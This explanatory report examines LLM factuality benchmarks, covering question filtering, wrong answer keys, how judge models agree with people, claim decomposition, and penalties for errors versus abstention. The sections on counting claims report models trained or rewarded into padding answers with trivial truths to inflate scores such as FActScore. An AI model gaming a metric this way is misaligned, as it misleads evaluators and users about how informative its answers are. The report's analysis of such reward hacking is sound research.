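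An example made up for this report shows how removing easy questions changes scores. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and model A gets 900 right while model B gets 800 right. Both models must be right on at least 700 of the same questions, and a benchmark maker removes 600 of those. On the remaining 400 questions, model A scores 75% and model B scores 50%, so the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 25.

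| | All 1,000 questions | The 400 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 75% |
| Model B | 80% | 50% |

Neither model has changed, but model A now appears to be wrong a quarter of the time, while its users find it wrong a tenth of the time. The gap between the models has grown from 10 points to 25, though their order is the same and B still makes twice as many mistakes as A. So a filter that removes only the questions everyone gets right preserves the ranking but makes the scores useless as estimates of how often a model is right in everyday use.

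Filters that depend on the mistakes of particular models can distort scores more. Two models could each be right 90% of the time and never miss the same question. If a benchmark maker keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, it will score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally reliable. Real filters have a weaker effect in the same direction. Because Wei and colleagues had picked questions that were hard for OpenAI's models, they also tested Anthropic's Claude models. The best of these got 28.9% right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that SimpleQA is hard for language models in general, but measuring how much the filter lowered the scores of OpenAI's models would require results on the questions the trainers rejected.

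Jackson and colleagues avoided singling out one company by testing their questions on models from many laboratories. However, they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate, filter and revise the questions, and they acknowledge that the wording might suit GPT-5 and related models. A benchmark can therefore favour a model that helped to write it or handicap a model that helped to filter it, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell how large either effect is. Lin and colleagues, who filtered questions with GPT-3, note that the model may have failed some of them because of unusual syntax rather than a misconception.

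Difficulty filters remove questions that models find easy, including some that many people can't answer. Every leading model may know what an abbreviation on a prescription means, for example, but many patients don't. Questions like that could account for much of the good that chatbots do, and a difficulty filter would remove them all. A veritist might defend hard questions on the grounds that a source does no good by telling people what they already know, but that only justifies removing questions that people find easy.

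### What the one-answer rule leaves out

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both require each question to have one short, correct answer. In SimpleQA, 82% of the answers are dates, people, numbers or places. The rule excludes, or at least strongly discourages, several kinds of question:

- **Contested questions**, on which informed people disagree. Either one poet composed the *Iliad* or more than one did, but nobody could put either answer in a key without taking sides.
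- **Evaluative questions**, such as whether an old car is worth repairing.
- **Vague questions**, such as whether a town is large. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a claim that two graphics cards differ by a "relatively small" amount in memory bandwidth. Nobody can check it without first deciding what counts as small.
- **Causal questions**, such as why an empire fell or why someone is always tired. Several answers can be true at once, and they can go into more or less detail.

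SimpleQA also requires answers that don't change over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series has to specify the season. This excludes most questions about current events, prices and opening hours.

How much these exclusions matter depends on the kind of question. If there is no true answer to whether the car is worth repairing, no V-value is at stake, and excluding the question loses nothing by Goldman's measure. But the contested question about the *Iliad* has a true answer in Goldman's sense even if scholars never agree on it, and a chatbot can move people towards or away from that answer. Excluding vague questions loses the most in clear cases. A model that called Tokyo a small town would be wrong even if no expert had settled where "small" begins.

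The loss of causal questions is probably the most serious. Grimm argues that purely intellectual curiosity consists mainly in asking why things are one way rather than another, such as why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. He contrasts this with questions that one could answer from a telephone directory. If he is right, the one-answer rule excludes many of the most intellectually valuable questions while admitting the least valuable. The rule does allow some causal questions, such as "which body's gravity is the main cause of the tides?", but a model could answer that correctly and still give a muddled explanation of why there are usually two high tides a day.

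TruthfulQA is less restrictive because it has a set of true answers and a set of false ones for each question, so it can include a question about the effects of cracking one's knuckles. FactBench is looser still, since it accepts any prompt whose answer a web search can check. Even so, the language model that sorted its prompts classified only 45.8% of them as checkable. This suggests that a test limited to questions with a single short answer covers a small part of what people use chatbots for. It doesn't mean that more than half of people's factual questions can't be checked, since some of the other prompts were presumably requests for things like stories, which don't need to be true.

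### Weighting by use

If model X is better at medicine and model Y is better at trivia, the weight given to each subject can change which model scores higher overall.

| | Medicine | Trivia | Equal weights | 80% medicine, 20% trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% |
| Model Y | 80% | 70% | 75% | 78% |

In a hypothetical comparison, model X scores 10 points higher than model Y on medical questions and 20 points lower on trivia. If the two subjects count equally, Y wins by 5 points. If 80% of the questions people ask are about medicine, X wins by 4. X leads whenever medicine makes up more than two-thirds of the questions, so a benchmark with equal numbers of medical and trivia questions would rank the models in the wrong order for users who mostly ask about their health.

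Models rank differently depending on the subject. When Jackson and colleagues tested models in late 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score on their index and led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. But GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model for the work they need it to do. They publish results by domain, so a hospital, for example, can compare models on health alone.

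The reversal in the table requires only that people ask about medicine more often than trivia, not that medical truths are more significant. Goldman averages over people and occasions, so a question that eighty people ask counts eighty times. Weighting by use is therefore much less controversial than weighting by interest. Someone who agrees with Goldman that interest should play only a modest role, or who rejects the argument from trivial truths altogether, still has no veritistic reason to weight a question that nobody asks as heavily as one that thousands of people ask.

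There is one respectable argument for equal weights. Fallis points out that Goldman counts each person's knowledge separately, so two people who know the same fact are twice as good as one, and he doubts that this is always right. Andrew Wiles's discovery of the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem seems much more valuable than another mathematician learning an existing proof of a different theorem. Perhaps what matters is how many different truths a community knows, regardless of how many people know each one. A benchmark that includes each question once and counts them all equally is a natural way to measure that.

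This might be a good way to judge an archive or a field of research, where it is often enough for one person to know something and write it down. It fits a chatbot less well. If ten thousand people ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller, each of them needs the right answer, and giving it to the first person doesn't help the others.

Frequency isn't enough either, if Fallis is right about interest. People may ask about song lyrics more often than drug interactions but care far more about drug interactions. One can count questions in a log of conversations, but not measure how much people care about the answers. Logs also reflect what people already think a chatbot is good for. If a model is bad at law, its users may learn to take legal questions elsewhere, and weighting by use would then hide the weakness.

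### The case for narrow questions

The best argument for short questions with one answer is that people can grade them reliably. Wei and colleagues say that restricting SimpleQA in this way made factuality "much more tractable" to measure. When they read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. Longer answers to open prompts are much harder to judge. Two people who used web searches to check the same statements in replies to FactBench prompts agreed on about 86% of them. The two figures come from different tasks, but the difference is large enough to matter. If graders often disagree, a gap of a few points between two models may only reflect who did the grading. Short questions are also quick and cheap to run, so a benchmark can include thousands, which reduces the effect of luck.

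This is a strong argument for trusting SimpleQA's comparisons between models. If one model beats another by ten points, it can very probably answer more questions of that kind correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether a change in training has made a model more accurate needs this sort of test, and a random sample of messy real prompts would work less well.

The need for reliable grading doesn't justify extending the result to other kinds of answer, selecting the topics, or removing easy questions. Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones. Graders can mark a question about a safe cooking temperature or the maximum dose of a painkiller just as reliably as one about a reality series. A benchmark maker could keep the one-answer format, take the topics from records of what people ask, keep the questions that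 every model gets right, and weight the results by how often people ask about each topic. This benchmark would be worse at separating the leading models, since they would all score very well, but its scores would be much better estimates of how often people get a true answer.

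## Who settles what is true, and how truths in a long answer are counted

Once a benchmark has its questions, someone still has to decide which answers are right. In Goldman's scheme the truth decides, but benchmark makers can't look that up directly, so they compare answers with something they can look up. As a result, researchers use "factual" for three different properties:

- An answer is true if things really are that way.
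- It matches the key if it agrees with the answer that the benchmark's makers recorded.
- It is supported if a particular document, or a set of search results, backs it up.

An answer's truth, its support in a source and its agreement with an answer key can differ. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so at least one is wrong. Suppose someone gives a model a page with the wrong date and tells it to answer from that page alone. If the model repeats the date, its answer is false but fully supported. If it gives the right date from memory, it will score lower on a test of support even though its answer is true. Whether either date matches the key depends on which page whoever wrote the key used.

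Testing for support is still reasonable when the reader wants to know what a source says, such as what a report claims about wind power. But if the reader wants to know whether wind power is cheap, a faithful summary of an inaccurate report will lower their V-value on that question.

### Four tests averaged into one score

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which combines all of this into one score, the simple average of its four parts. The last column gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest overall of the 15 models tested in late 2025.

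| Part | Task | What decides the grade | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer 2,104 short questions from memory | A key that Wikipedia must back | 76.4% |
| Search | Answer 1,884 harder questions with a search engine | A key that three people checked | 83.8% |
| Grounding | Write a long answer from a supplied document | Whether the prompt and document support every claim | 69.0% |
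| Multimodal | Answer 1,522 questions about images | A list of facts that people wrote, plus common knowledge and the image | 46.1% |
| FACTS score | | Average of the four | 68.8% |

Language models do all the grading. In the two parts with short answers, a judge model compares each reply with the answer key. In the grounding part, two judge models each check for claims that the document doesn't support, and one such claim fails the whole response. The judges also fail responses that are too vague to be useful. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the model replies only that the company had faced challenges. This reply counts as inaccurate even though it is supported and presumably true.

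For images, a response must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white text on the mural, when the name is in black text below the mural.

An average of four such different tests is hard to interpret. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus had similar overall scores, 52.0% and 51.3%. But o3 got 57.1% of the memory questions right and Claude only 30.6%, while on supplied documents Claude scored 62.1% and o3 36.2%. Cheng and colleagues say that the separate results are more informative. A further problem for estimating V-value is that a quarter of the score measures faithfulness to documents that nobody has checked for truth.

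### Wrong answers in the key

To estimate SimpleQA's error rate, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions after two people had agreed on each answer. In 56 cases, the third person's answer didn't match the key. Wei and colleagues attributed 15 of these mismatches to the automatic grader and 13 to the third person's carelessness. The other 28 came from faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions, questions with more than one right answer, and reputable sources that contradicted each other, so they estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. This method can't catch an error that all three people copied from the same page, which is a real possibility because Wikipedia was a source for most of the questions.

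*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a later and more thorough review by a team at Google, cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000. The team first removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another (119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and questions on overrepresented topics. These removals made up most of the cuts and had nothing to do with wrong answers. They left 1,218 questions. The team then compared sources, removed another 145 questions because they were ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected some answers to the questions it kept.

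The 145 are 12% of the questions that had survived to that point, four times the original estimate. But 12% is probably too high for SimpleQA as a whole. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and good models appear to get a question wrong when its answer key is wrong. Any benchmark that selects for difficulty has the same problem, because the filter picks up questions with wrong keys along with hard ones.

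These repairs changed scores noticeably. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as Haas and colleagues removed disputed questions and loosened the marking of numbers. It fell back to 55.6% when they dropped the easiest remaining questions. On the finished benchmark, it led second-placed GPT-5 by only 3.3 points. Wrong answer keys matter even more for models that are nearly always right. If 3% of keys are wrong, they can account for at most a twentieth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 40%, but they may account for more than half of the apparent errors of a model that scores 95%.

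Whether a numerical answer counts as true depends on how much error the answer key allows. SimpleQA asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and its key gives 2,111,578. A model that answered 2,111,532 was originally marked incorrect. The revised key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so the same answer is now marked correct, though it is still not the exact number. I think most visitors to the castle would accept that answer. But Haas and colleagues set these ranges by a general rule (about 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for large ones), without considering how much precision anyone needs.

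### How well model graders agree with people

Model graders do well on short answers, as SimpleQA's did, but much worse when checking a long response against a long document.

Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges for the grounding part on 320 responses that people had already rated. People had passed 252 of the responses and failed 68, counts that this reference calculated from the paper's published rates.

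| Judge | Good responses passed (of 252) | Bad responses caught (of 68) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 72% |
| Passing everything | 252 | 0 | 79% |

The benchmark uses these two judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the bad responses, and a judge that passed every response would have agreed with people more often than either judge did. Cheng and colleagues chose the two by a measure that gives good and bad responses equal weight, which is sensible because a judge that never fails a response is useless.

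These mistakes can have little effect on the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 245 responses in total, close to the 252 that people passed, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. But they may not cancel out to the same extent for every model being scored, so a gap of a few points between two models on this part may come from the judges.

People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled 300 claims from long answers and agreed on 78% of them. The automatic checker agreed with their consensus on 84%. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it was too strict. When the team regraded TruthfulQA replies with a different judge model, up to a third of the labels changed.

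### Medical errors that leave the score unchanged

Many benchmarks score answers to open-ended questions with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. A grader checks each item and adds up the points. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether medical rubrics detect mistakes. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had another model insert a single clinical error into each answer and leave the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. A grader then scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric.

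| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three, the most common result was that the error made no difference. But when twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, they judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

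A rubric can only catch an error that bears on one of its items. HealthBench's rubrics did fairly well when the altered answer told someone who needed urgent care to wait, scoring the original higher in 72.8% of those pairs. Anyone writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will think of that error. For wrong doses the figure was 19.9%, because few rubric writers list the correct dose of every drug an answer might mention. HealthBench Professional, which did worst, averages about two items per question, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench.

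Farrow and colleagues planted the errors, so their results don't show how often real answers contain such mistakes. They also didn't verify that the original answers were free of errors. Even so, a high rubric score is weak evidence that a medical answer contains nothing false, and better evidence that it contains the true statements its graders were looking for.

They then tried checking every claim in an answer against the web. On 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, this method picked out the planted error as a claim to check 88.7% of the time and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of those flagged claims were real errors.

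### Splitting a long answer into claims

This claim-by-claim approach goes back to FActScore, a method from 2023 for grading biographies that language models write. It works as follows:

1. A language model goes through the text sentence by sentence and breaks it into "atomic" facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. The system retrieves passages about the person from Wikipedia.
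3. A model labels each statement as supported by the passages or not.
4. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total, known as factual precision.

SAFE (2024) extended this beyond biographies. It rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, for example changing "he joined the club" to "Adil Rami joined AC Milan". It then drops statements that aren't relevant to the question and checks the rest with web searches instead of Wikipedia. VeriScore, from later that year, extracts only statements that evidence could verify, partly because SAFE's relevance check discarded too many of them.

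Precision alone rewards saying very little. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the model with the highest precision on biographies averaged less than one claim per response. F1@K deals with this by bringing in K, the number of facts that a reader is supposed to want. If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, then:

- Precision: P = S / T
- Recall: R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
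- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long one makes 30 claims, 20 of them supported. (The figures are this reference's own.)

| | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer: 9 of 10 supported | 90% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Long answer: 20 of 30 supported | 67% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The short answer scores higher if the reader wants 5 facts, and the long one does if the reader wants 20, even though the long one contains ten unsupported claims and the short one contains one. This is a reasonable way to combine reliability with something like Goldman's power, provided that K reflects how many facts readers want. But researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are comparing, which depends on how much those models write, not on how many facts readers want. Amatya and colleagues found that changing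 the group of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

The choice of evidence matters at least as much. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length and changed the ranking, though the biographies were no less true. VeriScore gives the same label to a false claim and to a true claim that its searches can't confirm, so a narrower source of evidence makes every model look worse, and models that correctly state obscure facts may lose the most.

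For this reason, FactBench's checker, VERIFY, uses evidence from web pages to label statements as supported, unsupported or undecidable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that its verdicts track human judgments more closely than those of earlier methods. "Undecidable" is a more accurate label than "unsupported" for a claim that the web doesn't settle, but it describes what the grader can determine, not whether the claim is true. A reader who believes an undecidable claim still has a true or false belief, unless the claim is too vague to be either.

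Some newer checkers keep the basic method and improve how they search. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses evidence among them instead of searching anew for each one. This saves money, but the method still requires a list of claims, and there is more than one way to make that list.

### There is no neutral way to count truths

*Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that an athlete was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A checker could count this as one fact or as three: that she was a medallist, where, and when. The same paper cites a comparison of methods for splitting text into claims, in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. Even when Amatya and colleagues ran their own method twice on the same responses, they got identical lists of claims less than half the time.

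Suppose an answer consists of the medal sentence, which is true, and a sentence that gives the wrong year for her retirement. The table, made for this report, shows what happens to the answer's precision.

| How the checker counts, or what the model adds | Supported | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence is one claim | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| The medal sentence is three claims | 3 | 4 | 75% |
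| Each sentence is one claim, but the model adds four trivial truths | 5 | 6 | 83% |

The trivial truths could be that she was a person, was born, was an athlete and took part in sport. The reader would learn nothing from them, and the wrong retirement year would remain. Splitting a false sentence into several claims can also earn it partial credit. If she actually won her medal in 1982, the medal sentence is false when scored as one claim but two-thirds true when scored as three.

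*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) assumes that there is a correct way to split an answer, down to claims that can't be split any further. It borrows from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, the theory that the world consists of simple facts that don't break down into others, and defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. But it's hard to say when a claim is indivisible. "She won a medal in 1986" implies that she competed in 1986, that she was alive then, and that somebody awarded medals. If these count as separate truths, the list has no obvious end, and if they don't, we need a reason to count "in 1986" as one. Treanor, in *Atoms and Knowledge*, finds a central ambiguity in the idea that what we know consists of atomic truths. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods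 for checking facts, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

Goldman's measure mostly avoids this difficulty because it starts from a question that interests someone. If Mary wants to know whether it will rain, her V-value depends on her belief about rain, not on how many truths a forecast contains. SimpleQA avoids the difficulty in the same way, since the question fixes what counts as one answer. A long answer comes with no list of the reader's questions, so the checker has to count whatever claims the model made, and the model can produce claims that suit the checker.

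A biography of Joe Biden that stated ten times that he is human would get a perfect FActScore. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how easily models can learn to exploit this. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of trivial statements, and its score rose from 54% to 83%. Another version, which mostly repeated easy facts in different words, reached 78%. Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, reached 82% once it had learned to write trivial statements.

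Models can also learn to do this without anyone intending it. Amatya and colleagues reproduced a training method that rewarded a model for claims supported by evidence, and the reward rose as the model added true claims irrelevant to the prompt. About two-fifths of the biographies from every model that wrote at length contained such filler, including those from the model with no special training. Filtering it out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more varied prompts. Their audit suggests that the filter also removed many relevant claims, so the true effect is probably smaller. F1@K doesn't solve the problem because filler raises S, which increases both precision and recall.

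Jiang and colleagues' repair is to filter the claims before checking them. They drop any claim that follows from another one on the list, which deals with repetition. To deal with triviality, they weight each claim c by how surprising it is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Here H is a set of statements almost certain to be true of any subject, such as "this person exists", and P is the probability of the claim given H. A claim that is certain given H has a weight of 0, and the weight grows as the claim becomes less likely. The filter keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight. With the filter, scores for Mistral's trivial biographies fell from 83% to 36% and scores for GPT-2's fell from 82% to under 1%, while scores for normal biographies fell only from 54% to 50%.

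This is a good defence against cheating, but the count still isn't neutral, because someone has to choose H, and Jiang and colleagues let users write their own. A claim can also be surprising without being significant. A number from the Wichita telephone directory is very hard to guess, so it would get a high weight, even though almost nobody wants to know it.

Another approach, closer to Goldman's, starts with what the reader needs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents for each question, builds a list of relevant facts from them, and measures how many the answer covers, giving more weight to the important ones. This is like listing the reader's questions in advance, and trivial truths add nothing to coverage because they aren't on the list. But like a medical rubric, a list of expected facts can't catch false claims about anything it leaves out. *Beyond Precision* therefore also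 checks the precision of the answer's own claims, which brings back the problem of how to count them. Using both measures is still better than using either alone, because padding an answer with trivial truths can raise its precision but not its coverage.

### Misleading with true claims

An answer can also get every claim right and leave its reader worse off. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a new drug works. It replies that the trial lasted a year, that 60% of the patients who took the drug improved, and that few had side effects. All three claims are true, so the answer has a precision of 100%. It leaves out that 60% of the patients who took a placebo improved too. A reader who began with no idea whether the drug was better than a placebo, and now believes to degree 0.9 that it is, has gone from a V-value of 0.5 on that question to 0.1. (The example is this reference's own.)

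A checker that goes through the answer claim by claim can't detect this, because the problem isn't in any single claim. *SoK* describes this limit in terms from linguistics. Whether a claim is true is a matter of semantics (what the words mean), while whether it misleads is a matter of pragmatics (what a reader will infer from someone's choosing to say it). Farrow and colleagues met the same limit when checking medical answers against the web. They had to leave out the pairs in which the planted error was an omission, such as dropping the advice to come off an antidepressant gradually, because there was no false statement to look up.

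To notice an omission, a grader needs to know what should have been included. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares short previews of news articles with the full articles to find previews that are accurate but misleading because of what they omit. A list of required facts can serve the same purpose as the full article when grading a chatbot's answer, if the person writing the list thinks to include facts the answer might omit, such as those about a placebo group.

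Even a text that omits nothing can mislead through the order of its sentences. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) constructed deceptive texts by rearranging true statements. In one, the new order makes it look as if Amy's outing with John set off Mike's violence, which shifts some of the blame onto her. The existing checkers it tested scored below 65% at telling such texts from honest ones, where guessing would score 50%. The paper's own method also checks whether events come in the right order. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that any flat list of true-or-false checks, even with an extra check for order or importance, will miss how the parts of an answer fit together.

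## How much an error counts against not knowing

Once a grader has sorted a model's answers into right, wrong and withheld, someone has to decide how many points each is worth. A right answer earns the most, but it is less clear how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Philosophers were arguing about this long before chatbots existed.

In 1896 the American philosopher William James gave would-be knowers two commandments: "we must know the truth; and we must avoid error". As Fallis notes, James thought of these as separate laws. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth, so anyone who accepts both commandments needs a way to trade one off against the other.

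Fallis compares several views of how to weigh gaining truth against avoiding error. He reads Goldman as implicitly giving the two equal weight. René Descartes and David Hume put more weight on avoiding error, and Descartes even recommended not relying on other people's testimony. James seems to have put more weight on gaining truth, since he thought it irrational to follow a rule that would stop him from ever recognising certain kinds of truth. Isaac Levi, Keith Lehrer, Hartry Field and Philip Kitcher think the right weight depends on practical considerations in each case, so avoiding error probably matters more in medicine than in sport.

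Fallis uses this debate to explain a disagreement about free speech. John Stuart Mill opposed government regulation of speech partly because censors make mistakes and will suppress truths along with falsehoods. Goldman thinks it may sometimes be better not to spread a dubious claim if people are likely to believe it. Fallis suspects that both are right about the facts, since free access leads to more true beliefs and restriction leads to fewer false ones. They disagree about how much weight to give each result. A company that decides how cautious to make a chatbot has the same problem, because a more cautious model will usually withhold some true answers along with the false ones.

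A model that gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another is better however heavily errors are penalized. But a model often gets more right partly by guessing more, and if it also gets more wrong, the ranking depends on the penalty.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

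- Answering: p − (1 − p)L
- Abstaining: 0

Answering is better when p is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer when p is above the confidence threshold:

t = L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The penalty L that produces a given threshold t is L = t / (1 − t), so someone who wants answers only when they are at least 95% likely to be right needs a penalty of 19.

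Scoring rules that use different units are easier to compare when each is rescaled so that an error scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1. Answering then scores p on average, and t is the score for abstaining. This comparison and the table are original to this report.

| Scoring rule | Right | No answer | Wrong | L | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goldman's graded measure, for a birthday | 1 | 1/365 | 0 | 1/364 | 1/365 |
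| Goldman's trichotomous measure | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA truth score | 1 | 1 | 0 | No finite value | 1 |

With a threshold of 0, accuracy always favours guessing.

At the other extreme, TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" scores as well as a correct answer. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions and people were truthful on 94%, but a model that replied "no comment" to all 817 questions would have scored 100%. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also scored whether replies were informative. If only replies that are both truthful and informative count, abstentions and errors both score zero, and the measure is close to plain accuracy again.

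The truth score alone is the kind of rule that James called irrational, because a model could get full marks without ever stating a truth. His objection applies only to rules under which nothing short of certainty could justify an answer, so it doesn't rule out a threshold of 99%.

### Goldman's two scales

If we double the three values on Goldman's trichotomous measure (1, 0.5 and 0) and subtract 1, we get 1, 0 and −1, the points that AA-Omniscience gives for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. This only changes the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it can't affect which of two models has the higher average. (This result and the one about birthdays below are this reference's own.)

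The net score is therefore an average V-value in different units, as long as users believe everything the model tells them and withhold judgment when it abstains. A net score of 67 out of 100 corresponds to an average V-value of 0.835, and a net score of 0 corresponds to 0.5, the V-value of someone with no opinion on any of the questions. The conversion also supports Fallis's reading of Goldman, because gaining a true belief raises the V-value of someone with no opinion by as much as gaining a false one lowers it.

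Goldman's graded measure gives the same result for yes-or-no questions, but not for open-ended ones. OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses September 10, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A person who knows nothing about the date and spreads belief evenly over the year believes the true date to degree 1/365. Someone who is certain of a wrong date believes the true one to degree 0. Compared with ignorance, confident error loses 1/365 and knowledge gains 364/365, so the penalty for error is only 1/364 of the gain from knowing.

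The graded measure is very close to plain accuracy, except that accuracy rewards blind guesses. On the graded measure, someone who picks a date at random and becomes certain of it has an expected V-value of 1/365, the same as before they picked.

If a question has n equally likely answers, the graded measure implies a penalty of 1/(n − 1) for a wrong answer, which is 1 for a yes-or-no question and 1/3 for a question with four options. The same deduction gives blind guessing an expected score of zero on a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI points out that some standardised tests have long deducted marks to discourage guessing.

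Goldman mostly keeps to yes-or-no questions, so he might not accept this extension of his measure to birthdays. Splitting the question into 365 yes-or-no questions, one for each date, doesn't avoid the result. Someone who is certain of the wrong date is right about 363 of the 365 dates, for a total V-value of 363. Someone who spreads belief evenly across the dates does hardly any better, with a total of about 363.005.

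This seems to misjudge how bad errors are. A nurse who is certain of the wrong dose seems much worse off than one who knows that she doesn't know it, however many doses are possible. A veritist could reply that the difference is practical, because the first nurse may harm a patient, or that it affects her later beliefs, because she has no reason to look up the dose. Both replies are reasonable, but in either case her V-value at the time doesn't capture the problem. The trichotomous measure is a better guide for scoring benchmarks because it doesn't count errors as nearly harmless when a question has many possible answers.

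### How small a penalty can reverse a ranking

OpenAI compares two of its small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

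We can find the penalty at which the order reverses by setting the two scores equal:

24 − 75L = 22 − 26L

This gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. The older model is better only if 25 wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good. OpenAI rounded its percentages, so the exact figure could be from about 0.02 to 0.06. The table shows the scores at various penalties, out of a maximum of 100.

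| Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 4% | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −13.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Philosophers disagree about how much weight an error should carry, but even James would probably not have chosen a penalty below 0.04. The newer model is therefore better on any reasonable view of the weight.

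OpenAI's principle that errors are worse than abstentions isn't enough by itself to move o4-mini out of first place, since a penalty of 0.01 per error would satisfy the principle and leave the model there.

Some reversals require a larger penalty. A model with 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones beats a model with 40 right and 60 wrong once the penalty is above 0.2. That is still well below Goldman's implicit penalty of 1, but a quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing might reject it.

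Once the penalty for an error is above about 0.85, a model that never answers scores higher than both OpenAI models. In general, a model outscores one that never answers only if its reliability (the share of its attempted answers that are right) is above the threshold set by the penalty. Reliability was 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini, so both fall below the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

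### AA-Omniscience from its launch to December 2026

The SimpleQA paper had suggested deducting some penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues set it at 1 for AA-Omniscience, and they calculate the net score from the numbers of correct (c), partially correct (p) and incorrect (i) answers and abstentions (a):

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Partially correct answers appear only in the denominator, so they count the same as abstentions. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

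At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. All the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

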